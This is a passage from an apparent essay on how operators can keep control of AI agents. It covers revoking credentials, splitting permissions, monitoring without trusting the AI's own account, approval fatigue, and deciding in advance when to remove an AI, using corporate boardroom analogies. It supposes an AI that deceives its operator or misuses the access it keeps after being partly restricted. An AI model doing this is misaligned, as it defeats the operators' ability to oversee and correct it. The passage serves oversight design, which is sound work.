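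Arm's second attempt to remove Wu succeeded because the authorities issued a new seal. The equivalent for an AI is the ability to control its access without its cooperation. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should cancel its active credentials and stop any pending actions. The operator also needs an up-to-date list of the agent's accounts and copies. Such controls will sometimes interrupt useful work, and a careless or malicious employee could use them to shut everything down.

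Separate permissions let an operator withdraw one power, such as making payments, without losing the rest of the AI's work. Market Basket's board similarly suspended Arthur T. Demoulas before deciding whether to dismiss him. But a partly restricted AI can still do harm with the access it keeps, much as Steve Jobs used his remaining months as Apple's chairman to plan a new company. Removing all access at once is safer if the operator suspects deception.

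OpenAI's directors learned too little from Altman to supervise him properly, which shows why the people in charge of an AI must be able to discover problems without relying on its own account. Outside testers and activity logs can help, but reviewing everything would be slow, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many approval requests may start to grant them without proper checks. Human reviewers should therefore concentrate on the few decisions that could do serious or lasting damage.

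Who makes the final decision also matters. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker, although a separate safety committee can halt the release. Someone whose pay and reputation don't depend on the AI is more likely to stop it, but may know less about it and sometimes stop it without good reason.

Users need time to adapt. OpenAI had to restore GPT-4o after removing it without notice, but retired it successfully once most people had moved to newer models. Running both models for months is expensive. A long notice period would also be dangerous if the old model had a serious fault, so the operator should reserve the right to withdraw a model immediately in an emergency.

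Finally, the operator should decide in advance how large a loss it would accept to remove the AI, and what evidence would justify doing so. OpenAI's directors stood by Altman's dismissal on 19 November 2023, then agreed to his return two days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to give in to such pressure, though it could also commit the operator to removing the AI at a large loss over a false alarm.
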